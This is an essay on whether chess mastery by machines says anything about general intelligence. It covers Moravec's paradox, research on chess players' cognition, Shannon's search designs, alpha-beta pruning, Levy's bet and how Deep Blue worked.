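In their 1958 paper *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, Newell, Shaw and Simon called chess the intellectual game *par excellence* and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Some histories misdate this line. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence*, for example, attributes it to a 1973 article by Simon and the psychologist William Chase. The date matters because in 1958 the ten-year deadline for a computer champion still lay ahead, and psychologists had done little research on what makes a chess player strong.

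A 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, describes the first AI researchers as convinced that a few great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour. The researchers believed they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other tasks.

Nobody set out the argument step by step, but it needs something like these four premises:

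1. A task that people find hard demands more intelligence than a task they find easy.
2. People who master chess have high general ability.
3. A machine can play chess well only by using processes similar to those of a strong human player.
4. Those processes also solve other problems that call for intelligence.

If all four claims are true, a machine that plays like a champion already has much of what general ability requires. The claims about processes matter most, because a machine that played as people do, using methods that also worked elsewhere, would be impressive even if chess were easy and chess masters were otherwise ordinary. The claims about difficulty and mastery explain why researchers chose chess rather than, say, walking across a crowded room.

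### Moravec's paradox

Arithmetic is a counterexample to the idea that hard tasks demand more intelligence. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that a computer produced more than a billion digits in 1989. The philosopher John Searle made the same point about Deep Blue, saying that building machines that play chess better than we do was no more important than building pocket calculators that add better than we do (New York Times report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, 1996).

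The premise fails even more clearly on tasks that people find easy, which turned out to be very hard for machines. By 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good draughts. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Many attempts failed completely, and Moravec judged the results much worse than a six-month-old child's.

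By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that played chess as well as the top 100 players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find ordinary chess pieces and move them would have been complicated and unreliable. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for adults, such as chess, were easier to program than tasks easy for small children, such as seeing and moving.

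Moravec also tried to measure the gap. He compared the nerve circuits that detect edges and movement in the retina with computer programs that did similar work, and estimated that matching one retina took a billion calculations a second, the full power of a leading supercomputer. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get a figure for the whole brain. He then put the average computer of 1991 a million times ahead of people in arithmetic, about level with them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times behind them in perception, movement and common sense. The figures are very rough, because he extrapolated from one well-understood circuit to the entire brain. But if they are even approximately right, chess was about halfway between arithmetic and perception on the scale of difficulty for machines.

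In his 2000 essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec recalled a common opinion in AI laboratories that ordinary computers could match any human skill if someone wrote the right program. That seemed obvious in the 1950s, when one computer did the calculations of thousands of people. Computer vision researchers had a different impression because, on a computer that carried out a million instructions a second, one picture filled the memory and a serious analysis of it took hours. Researchers who worked only on games and logic would not have run into this limit.

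### The evolutionary explanation and its critics

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain had become very efficient at both. We don't notice how remarkable these abilities are because everyone has them, and so do most animals. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain is poorly organised for it, but people had no competitors to show how bad they were at it until computers arrived.

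Moravec's account has the same weakness as I. J. Good's argument about the lizard, since evolutionary age is a poor guide to engineering difficulty. Moravec had a stronger case than Good because he was explaining a difference that robotics researchers had already encountered, but his account does not show that the difference would last.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the explanation and the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. They also tend to avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices or reading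 undeciphered scripts.

To illustrate Narayanan's point, suppose there are 100 tasks. Twenty-five are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people would not help predict how hard it is for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task they discuss that is hard for people will be easy for machines, and vice versa. The paradox will then look like a law, although the researchers created the pattern by choosing which tasks to discuss.

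The history of computer vision supports Narayanan. For decades people cited vision as a prime example of the paradox, but machines became much better at recognising objects in about 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement dated from the 1980s. Anyone who had used the paradox to predict that vision would stay hard for machines would have been wrong.

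His criticism of the paradox as a forecasting rule is convincing, but it doesn't justify the premise that a task's difficulty for people measures the intelligence it demands. Arithmetic and the early robots are clear exceptions, and a few such exceptions are enough to show that the measure is unreliable. His examples of tasks that are easy or hard for both people and machines show only that it is sometimes right.

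Narayanan also better explains why chess suited computers. He thinks the important distinction is between closed domains, which have complete rules, and open ones, such as law or medicine, where almost any fact may matter. Shannon chose chess as a first problem for its exact rules and clear goal, which also make it unlike most problems that people need intelligence to solve. The rules do not make chess easy, though. Searle called it mathematically "trivial" because every position has a best move, but Shannon had calculated that finding that move by following every line to the end of the game would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years.

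Narayanan uses the same distinction to argue that superhuman reasoning in open domains is a myth. This claim is less certain, because language models have begun to solve research problems in mathematics. He could answer that a mathematical proof is either valid or not, which makes mathematics more like chess than like law.

### General ability in chess players

The belief that chess masters are generally clever is much older than computers. Ensmenger describes chess as a prestigious game, long associated with kings, scholars and individual genius, and says many people saw skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted in hindsight that somebody should have paid attention to the brilliant players who were otherwise unexceptional, and to the brilliant people who played mediocre chess.

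Individual cases cannot show how common such people are. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) provides the best evidence. It combined the results of 19 studies that measured both traits in about 1,800 participants. Many of the studies measured chess skill by Elo rating, an estimate of playing strength calculated from results against rated opponents. The table gives the average correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

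| Measure | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| All cognitive measures together | 0.24 |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Speed of mental processing | 0.24 |
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial ability | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.24 is positive but weak. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen chess players would also have the higher cognitive score in about 58 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. The link was even weaker among adults and ranked players, the groups that matter most to the argument. For fluid reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults, and it was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. General ability does little to explain differences in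 skill among players who are already good.

These figures may understate the connection because they come from comparisons among chess players only. People who find the game very difficult often give it up, so the remaining players differ less in ability than the whole population. A 2017 meta-analysis by several of the same researchers found that players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, so the average player did better than roughly seven in ten non-players. This could mean that chess improves general ability or that abler people are more likely to take up the game.

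The premise about mastery is therefore partly true. Someone who knows only that a stranger plays chess well can reasonably expect the stranger to score slightly above average on other tests, but not to have an exceptional mind.

### What chess masters remember

If general ability explains only a little of chess skill, masters must have some other advantage. Shannon suggested that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations and, when a new position resembles one of them, concentrates on the moves that usually work there. Masters do not simply examine far more moves. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to choose a move and describe their thoughts aloud. In one case that Shannon reports, the master followed sixteen lines of play, none longer than nine single moves, and considered only 44 positions.

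Chase and Simon tested this kind of explanation in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a position to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked each to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, all three players placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner.

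The master therefore did not have an unusually good memory in general. Real games contain familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and a master can remember each group as one item. Similarly, an English speaker can glance at the sentence "the dog chased the ball" and repeat it, but would struggle with the same letters in random order.

Only three people took part in the experiment. When Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet later pooled the results of many similar studies, they found that stronger players did have a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance. The much larger advantage on real positions remained. In a companion article, Simon and Chase estimated that a master recognises about 50,000 patterns.

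These findings weakened the case for chess as a measure of intelligence. Most of what separates a master from a beginner is knowledge of chess, which takes years to acquire and has little use for anything else. Simon helped to show this in the same year that historians have wrongly given for his claim about the core of the intellect.

### Why the correlation does not carry over to machines

Even a strong correlation among people would have been poor evidence about a machine. Suppose, for example, that a player's chess score is the sum of general ability, chess practice and calculation, meaning the number of positions the player can check. People check so few positions that their calculation counts as zero. A second test, planning a trip across an unfamiliar city, depends only on general ability.

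| Player | General ability | Chess practice | Raw calculation | Chess score | Trip-planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| David | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Machine | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Among the four people, chess and trip planning scores have a correlation of 0.96, four times the average that Burgoyne and colleagues found. A straight line fitted to the four people's scores describes them accurately and might work well for a fifth person. It predicts that a player with 15 points for chess will get about 9.6 for trip planning, but the machine gets zero. The prediction fails because the machine gets all its chess points from calculation, which explained none of the differences among the people's scores.

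Deep Blue was an extreme case of this. According to the Washington Examiner, it could evaluate 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes available for an average move. That is about 800 million times as many as De Groot's master considered.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described how little the machine could do besides play chess. He listed some simple questions about the game that it could not answer. One was whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one. It will not, because bishops move diagonally and so stay on squares of the same colour. Another was "What is checkmate?" Deep Blue could recognise checkmate on the board but could not answer a question about it.

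Practically everyone who plays like a grandmaster knows what checkmate means. People learn chess from other people or from books, so they need language, eyesight and some understanding of what a game is before they play their first move. Deep Blue's engineers supplied the rules in a form that required none of these.

### Hofstadter's prediction

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter directly linked chess to general intelligence in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He thought programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but not programs that could only play chess. As Davis quotes him, they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

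Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole. For example, a player who notices that an opponent always panics when short of time has learned something not in the rules or on the board. Hofstadter thought a program would need this ability to beat every human player, and that a program with it could not be confined to chess.

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* reports that the machine won the opening game but Kasparov won the match 4–2. By then, a decade of advances in computer chess had changed Hofstadter's mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess just as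 one can fly without flapping one's wings.

With his comparison to flight, Hofstadter gave up the idea that a champion must play by human processes, but he kept the description of human players. The comparison also resolves Shannon's dilemma, since it separates the result from the process that produces it. But Hofstadter also changed his opinion of chess. In 1979 he regarded it as a creative pursuit, comparable to composing music or writing literature, but in 1996 he ranked it below them because it lacked their emotional depth.

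Hofstadter's change of mind is not fully convincing as an argument about chess, since the game had not changed since 1979. He had instead learned that there was another way to play it. He admitted as much to an interviewer in 2007, saying he would not have predicted that a program with such a dull design would beat the world champion.

Davis thought Hofstadter's 1979 prediction had sounded far-fetched even at the time, but he defended the idea behind it. He believed Kasparov won the 1996 match by stepping back from the individual games, working out where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis thought a later machine might overcome this advantage in chess, and Deep Blue did so the following year. He argued that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more adaptable than one who cannot. That is a good reason to value abstraction, but it no longer links abstraction to winning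 at chess, and Hofstadter's prediction depended on that link.

### Playing well without playing like a person

Shannon thought a chess program should calculate more than a person would and select less carefully, because computers were fast and accurate but weak at analysis and recognition. He wrote that he was not suggesting "we should design the strategy in our own image". He thought a machine would also have the advantage that it would not make simple blunders, move on instinct out of laziness, or become careless in a winning position.

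Shannon did expect some selection to be necessary. He calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions. At a million positions a second, which he called very optimistic, a single move would take more than 16 minutes and the play would still be weak. These figures show why others could reasonably think that a champion machine would have to choose its moves much as a master does, although Deep Blue could later evaluate a billion positions in five seconds.

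Simon admitted this error in 1996, telling the New York Times he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with the best players. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." In his view, human thought combines a great capacity for recognition with selective search. Deep Blue judged positions in a sophisticated way and discarded useless lines, so he considered its method similar to a human player's, though it combined the two in different proportions.

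The proportions differ too much for this to help the original argument. A player who considers 44 positions must already know which few moves deserve attention, and that knowledge, which is most of what makes a master, is far less necessary for a machine that considers 36 billion. The machine's success is therefore weak evidence about how people think, even if one calls its work a kind of thinking, as Simon did.

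Kasparov and his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, said they had begun to sense intelligence in Deep Blue. Friedel thought that as it searched more deeply, "mere tactics are translating into strategy". Their impression deserves some weight, because few people understood chess better than Kasparov. But they were inferring how the machine worked from its moves. A long enough calculation can find the same move that a human player would reach through a strategic plan, so they could not tell from the moves alone which had produced them.

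### Chess methods on other problems

The claim that chess methods would carry over to other tasks began as a practical hope. Shannon listed eight kinds of machine that a solution to chess might help people build: machines to design electrical filters, design switching circuits, route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics, translate languages, make decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate a melody and carry out logical deductions. He thought all of them were possible in the immediate future.

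He based this on three features that the tasks share with chess. The computer has to handle things other than numbers, such as words or circuits. It needs trial and error and something like judgement, because no fixed calculation gives the answer. And its solutions can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, as with a filter that works well but is not the best possible.

The tasks also differ in ways that Shannon did not discuss. A chess program can list every legal move and test whether a position is checkmate. A program that simplifies equations has similar advantages, because the rules of algebra determine each permitted step. A translator has no complete list of possible sentences and no exact test for a finished translation. Methods for searching through chess moves were therefore much more likely to help with algebra than with translation.

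Shannon recognised that his program would lack some important human abilities. It would not learn from its mistakes, and only a programmer could improve it. He also observed that a person can grasp the general principle of a chess situation from one or two examples, whereas a computer needs an exact description that includes every exception. People need to learn from experience and generalise from a few examples when they face an unfamiliar subject, so a program that can do neither could become very strong at chess without getting better at anything else.

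Ensmenger thinks this is largely what happened. He argues that computer chess produced many papers, programs and tournaments but few fundamental insights, and that its most successful techniques drew researchers away from more general ideas. In the usual design, only the part that scores a position requires much knowledge of chess, and some evidence suggests that programs played better with less of that knowledge. Ensmenger wrote in 2011, so his verdict covers only the earlier generations of game-playing programs.

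Deep Blue's hardware was specialised too. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec estimated that its chess chips did the work of a computer that carries out 3 trillion instructions per second. Its general-purpose part could carry out only 1 billion. Deep Blue therefore had about one three-thousandth as much computing power for other tasks as it had for chess, and its engineers would still have had to write a new program for each one.

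### What Newell, Shaw and Simon meant by success

Newell, Shaw and Simon have a better defence than this record suggests, because they wanted a program that played as people do, not just one that played well. In the 1958 paper they considered that someone might find a trick, a device as different from a human player as a wheel is from a leg. They wrote that such a device might play excellent chess but would not help anyone understand human thought. They saw no sign of one at the time.

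Deep Blue was the kind of device they had described. If by a "successful chess machine" they meant one that succeeds by human methods, Deep Blue's victory does not refute their claim about the core of the intellect. This reading also fits their work on logic, in which they compared their program's steps with those of a person thinking aloud. Ensmenger places them in a wider debate over whether AI had to simulate human intelligence or only reproduce its results.

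The defence does not extend to the forecast Simon and Newell had made a year earlier, which did not specify how a champion computer would play. A newspaper reader could check whether a computer had won the championship, but not whether the program resembled a human mind. By using the championship as the public sign of progress, Simon and Newell encouraged people to rely on a result that a trick could produce.

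A program that used a master's methods probably would not have reached the core of human thought either. Suppose programmers had entered 50,000 chess patterns by hand, each with a suitable move. The machine might consider only a few dozen positions and choose much the same moves as a master, but it would be as useless outside chess as Deep Blue. The master learned his patterns by playing and studying, and the same ability to learn would have let him become a doctor or a violinist instead. To support the claim of 1958, a machine would have had to learn chess in a way that also worked for other subjects, and its chess results could not show whether it had.

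## How computers came to beat the world chess champion

Shannon's 1950 paper also contained a design for a chess program. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, writes that chess programs and machines still followed Shannon's basic outline half a century later. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips in Deep Blue, so this includes the machine that beat Kasparov. Shannon's program lists the legal moves, scores the positions they lead to, and looks ahead to compare the scores, which a patient person could also do with pencil and paper.

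### Scoring a position

An evaluation function turns a position into a number, usually measured in pawns. Shannon's example subtracts Black's total from White's for each item in the table, multiplies the difference by the item's weight, and adds up the results.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kings | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Badly placed pawns (three kinds) | −0.5 |
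| Legal moves | 0.1 |

The king is worth 200 so that no other advantage can make up for losing it.

Suppose White has one more rook than Black, but one fewer bishop and one fewer pawn. White also has one more badly placed pawn than Black, and can make 34 legal moves to Black's 29. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, so White is ahead by about a pawn. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and said the last two weights were rough guesses.

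### Minimax search

A game tree is the branching set of all moves and replies that can follow from a position. No computer can follow the tree of a whole chess game to the end, so a program using minimax search stops after a fixed number of half-moves (a half-move is one player's move). It then scores the positions it has reached and works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest.

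In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The table uses made-up scores for the nine final positions, chosen to give the same three values.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +2 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, +2 | −6 |

White can score at most +6 after move A, and Black will not allow that. But White's worst score after A is +1, while White could lose most of a queen's value after either of the other two moves, so the program plays A.

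### Alpha-beta pruning

The program can make the same choice by scoring only six of the nine positions. After it scores the three replies to A, White is sure of at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores +5, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6, and the program skips the third.

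This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the lowest score White is already sure of getting, and beta is the highest score Black already has to allow. In a deeper tree, the program tracks both and drops a line of play as soon as it finds that one player would have avoided it earlier. This pruning never changes the value of the best move, whereas a heuristic that discards unpromising moves might.

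The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves.

| Order | Positions scored |
|---|---|
| A first, and Black's best reply to B and C first | 5 |
| As in the table above | 6 |
| B, then C, then A | 9 |

The difference is much larger in chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves in an average position. If a program looks six half-moves ahead, a full search must score

35<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.8 billion final positions,

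while a search with the best possible ordering scores

2 × 35<sup>3</sup> − 1 ≈ 86,000.

The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. But to be sure that the reply is good, the program has to check every answer to it. The search therefore alternates between looking at one move and all of them, and only three of the six half-moves multiply the work by 35.

A program can't know the best order before it searches, but it can guess well by trying captures first, or by using the results of a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. Hsu writes that, with good ordering, a program can look roughly twice as far ahead as plain minimax search allows.

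McCarthy wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta*, that people prune in this way when they play, but that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had not noticed it. Shannon therefore assumed no pruning when he estimated that looking three moves ahead, with about 30 legal moves per position, would take more than 16 minutes. With perfect pruning, the same machine would need to score only about 54,000 final positions, which would take about a twentieth of a second.

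### The horizon effect

A fixed stopping point can make the scores badly wrong. In Shannon's example, a program that stops just after White has taken Black's queen scores White as nine pawns ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen in return. He concluded that a program should score only quiet positions, in which no exchange is under way.

Programmers dealt with this by adding quiescence search. When the program reaches its normal limit, it keeps examining captures until one side has none left or does better by not capturing. Hsu cites an early measurement in which adding quiescence search improved play as much as searching four half-moves further ahead. Quiescence search usually makes the program examine two to four times as many positions, while four more half-moves can multiply the number by up to a thousand.

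A related problem is harder to fix. Suppose a program looks four half-moves ahead, and its bishop is trapped and will be lost on the opponent's next move. The program can delay the loss by pushing a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, which forces the opponent to spend a move taking the pawn. It can then do the same with a second pawn. The bishop is now captured on the sixth half-move, beyond the program's search. Losing two pawns scores better than losing a bishop, so the program gives up the pawns and then loses the bishop anyway. Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

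Simple quiescence search does not help here, because the search stops on the program's own turn, and the program may leave the position as it is. Searching deeper moves the horizon further away but does not remove it.

### Why Type A beat Type B

Shannon gave the name Type A to programs that examine every move to a fixed depth, an approach now called brute-force search. He preferred a Type B program, which would follow each line until the position was quiet, looking at least two moves ahead and perhaps as many as ten. It would also examine only promising moves, giving priority to checks, captures and attacks, and become more selective as it looked further ahead.

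Early computers were so slow that this kind of selection seemed unavoidable. Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1957 and was the first to play complete games of ordinary chess, looked four half-moves ahead and considered seven moves at each. It took around eight minutes to examine the resulting 2,800 or so positions. Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT ten years later, was also a Type B program, according to *MacHack Attack*. It considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two half-moves and nine at each of the next two, which led to at most about 18,000 final positions, compared with 1.5 million if it had examined all 35 moves each time.

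The weakness of Type B was its filter. Shannon warned that it must not reject moves that only look bad at first, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. A filter that kept the best move 97 times out of 100 would still discard it at least once in about 70 per cent of 40-move games. The second-best move would often do almost as well, but a strong opponent needs only one serious mistake to win.

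Results between programs gradually favoured Type A. In a match by telegraph in 1966–67, a Type A program from Moscow beat a Type B program from Stanford by three points to one, with two wins and two draws. Four games are weak evidence, but stronger evidence followed. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University gave up selective search in 1973 with their program Chess 4.0, and its successors dominated American computer chess for most of the decade. The programmers of Blitz, which began as a selective program, found that the time selective search saved was often not worth the risk. They switched to examining every move once they had a Cray supercomputer, and won the computer world championship in 1983.

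Type A programs also improved whenever computers got faster, whereas programmers had to improve a filter by hand. But the winning programs combined the two types. They examined every move near the start of each line, as in Type A, but they also used quiescence search and followed forcing moves further than others, as Shannon had recommended for Type B. He was right about where to stop the search, but wrong that programs needed to discard most moves before searching them.

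### Playing strength from Mac Hack to Deep Thought

Elo ratings make it possible to follow the programs' progress. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected share of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 per cent. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, quotes typical ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional.

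In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play people in a tournament. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits Greenblatt with adding fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of chess, and rates the program at 1400, the level of a good high-school player. A writer for ChessBase believes its official American rating was 1523, and reports that it beat a player rated 1720. By either rating, the best program in the year of Simon and Newell's deadline was more than a thousand points below a world champion.

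The table shows how speed and strength rose over the next thirty years. Most of the speeds are approximate, and American ratings are not exactly comparable with international ones.

| Program | Positions per second | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, 1957 | 6 | Beginner |
| Mac Hack, 1967 | 10 | 1400 to 1523 |
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | A few thousand | About 2000 |
| Belle, 1983 | 160,000 | About 2200, a US master |
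| Deep Thought, 1988 | 700,000 | Over 2650 in 25 games (US scale) |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 100 million | Lost 4–2 to Kasparov |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

Belle, from Bell Laboratories, was much faster than its predecessors because it ran on hardware built only for chess. Deep Thought, which began as a project by Hsu and other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, put Belle's approach on a chip. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a game at normal tournament speed. A computer had beaten a grandmaster in 1977, but only in a blitz game, in which each player has five minutes. Hsu attributes the eleven-year gap to the simple mistakes that even the best players make when they have to hurry.

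### Levy's bet

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a casual game at a party given by Donald Michie. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and they bet £500 on it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the stakes more than doubled when Michie, Papert and another computer scientist later joined McCarthy's side. Levy was much easier to beat than the world champion, so McCarthy's forecast was more modest than the one Simon and Newell had made in 1957.

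For most of the period, no program came close. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying there had seemed to be no point in a formal match before 1977, "because none of them were good enough". In Toronto in 1978, he played Chess 4.7, which ran on one of the fastest computers of the time. The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* records that he drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a final score of 3.5–1.5.

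In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win his bet and would still win if it were extended by ten years. He doubted that a program would soon become an International Master, partly because of the lack of new ideas over the previous two decades. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz 4–0. Hsu describes Levy and the program as about equally strong, but Levy knew computers' typical weaknesses and exploited them. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, a year after the extended bet would have expired.

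Levy got the date right, but his reasoning was partly wrong, because programs improved far more through speed and better engineering than through the conceptual progress he had been looking for. He was right that his knowledge of their weaknesses would protect him for a long time.

### How Deep Blue worked

IBM published how Deep Blue worked, though people sometimes claim it never did. Hsu described the chips in 1999, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu described the whole system in *Deep Blue* (2001), which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the following year. They credited the victory to several factors, including the chess chip, parallel search at more than one level, deeper search of important lines, and a complex evaluation function.

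The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips. In Hsu's account of a search twelve half-moves deep, one processor examined the first four half-moves, which gave about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four half-moves further, reaching about a million positions, and the chips examined the last four half-moves. The general-purpose processors therefore covered two-thirds of the depth but handled less than one per cent of the positions, so they could be selective about which lines to extend. They followed some forcing lines for about 40 half-moves.

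Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position. To find a move, the chip used a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square. The circuits for occupied squares sent signals along the lines on which their pieces could capture, and the chip picked the most valuable enemy piece the signals reached. That piece's circuit then sent signals back to find the least valuable piece that could take it. The chip therefore considered capturing a queen with a pawn before capturing a pawn with a queen, which is a good order for alpha-beta pruning.

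The chip scored positions in two stages. It first made a quick estimate based on the most important features. It ran a slower calculation only when that estimate was too close to be decisive, which happened in about 15 per cent of positions. The slower calculation covered features such as pawn structure and king safety. Before the king had castled, for example, it worked out how safe the king would be on either side of the board and in the centre, then combined the three results according to how easily the king could reach each place.

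Much of this knowledge was new in 1997. The year before, Deep Blue had been level with Kasparov after four games, but he had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. He and his colleagues put more chess knowledge into the redesigned chip and made its weights adjustable so they could correct a weakness during a match. They changed the weights between games in 1997. They could have made the system two to four times as fast with more work on the software, but chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

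Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5. Hsu used this result and Kasparov's rating of about 2815 to calculate a performance rating of about 2875 for Deep Blue, but he warned against taking it too seriously after only six games. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, he would have won the match by the same margin. The match showed that the machine could compete with the world champion, but it was too short to show which was stronger.

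### Hardware and software

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimates that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. The evidence on causes is very noisy but consistent with faster hardware accounting for roughly half the gain and better software for the rest.

Hsu's tests suggest that speed was only part of the explanation. Early in 1997, he and his colleagues played a single chess chip against two of the best commercial programs. A hardware fault and a slow clock had reduced the chip to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as those programs ran on a personal computer. The chip won all ten games. Hsu concluded with about 95 per cent confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger in play between machines. Because the speeds were about the same, that advantage must have come mainly from what the chip searched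 and how it scored positions.

The result probably overstates how much stronger the chip would have been against people. Hsu noted that the chips kept exploiting the same serious weaknesses in the commercial programs, and said the ratings from these games had no bearing on real playing strength. Similarly, according to *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, testing the newer program Stockfish against its own earlier versions exaggerates its improvement.

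It may not be possible to separate the contributions of hardware and software exactly, because each makes the other more valuable. A faster computer can search deeper, so it benefits more from the same software. Perfect pruning saves as much work in a search of six half-moves as making the computer about 21,000 times as fast, which is a little over 14 doublings of speed, while the saving at two half-moves is equivalent to less than five doublings.

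### Why ten years became forty

The 1957 forecast failed because the selective search that Simon and Newell had counted on never became reliable enough, and the method that worked needed an enormous amount of computing power, which took decades to become available. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress since 1951 as fairly regular, so the failure was not due to a halt in the field.

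Based on the speeds in the table, Deep Blue examined about 33 million times as many positions a second as Bernstein's program had 40 years earlier. That is 25 doublings, or one every 19 months. At the same pace, a program in 1967 would have examined about 450 positions a second, or some 80,000 in three minutes. Even with perfect pruning, it would have looked only about six half-moves ahead, half as far as Deep Blue did before any extensions.

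This calculation uses a growth rate that nobody could have known in 1957, and part of the growth came from special chips and from using many processors at once. It also leaves out improvements in evaluation. But it shows that a brute-force program had almost no chance of becoming champion within ten years, so meeting the deadline depended on a breakthrough in selective search.

### What could be used elsewhere

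Unlike Kasparov, Deep Blue could not learn much from its own games, so its builders studied its mistakes and changed the weights. Hsu wrote that chess computers have no common sense and optimise exactly what their programmers tell them to, so the builders had to add knowledge that no chess book contains because no human player would need it.

Even draughts would have required different chips, because the 64 circuits were laid out to represent a chessboard. The rest of the machine was an ordinary supercomputer of a type that IBM also sold for scientific and business work. Minimax search and alpha-beta pruning apply to any game in which two players take turns and can see the whole position, provided someone can write a good evaluation function. Programs for draughts and Othello used the same methods.

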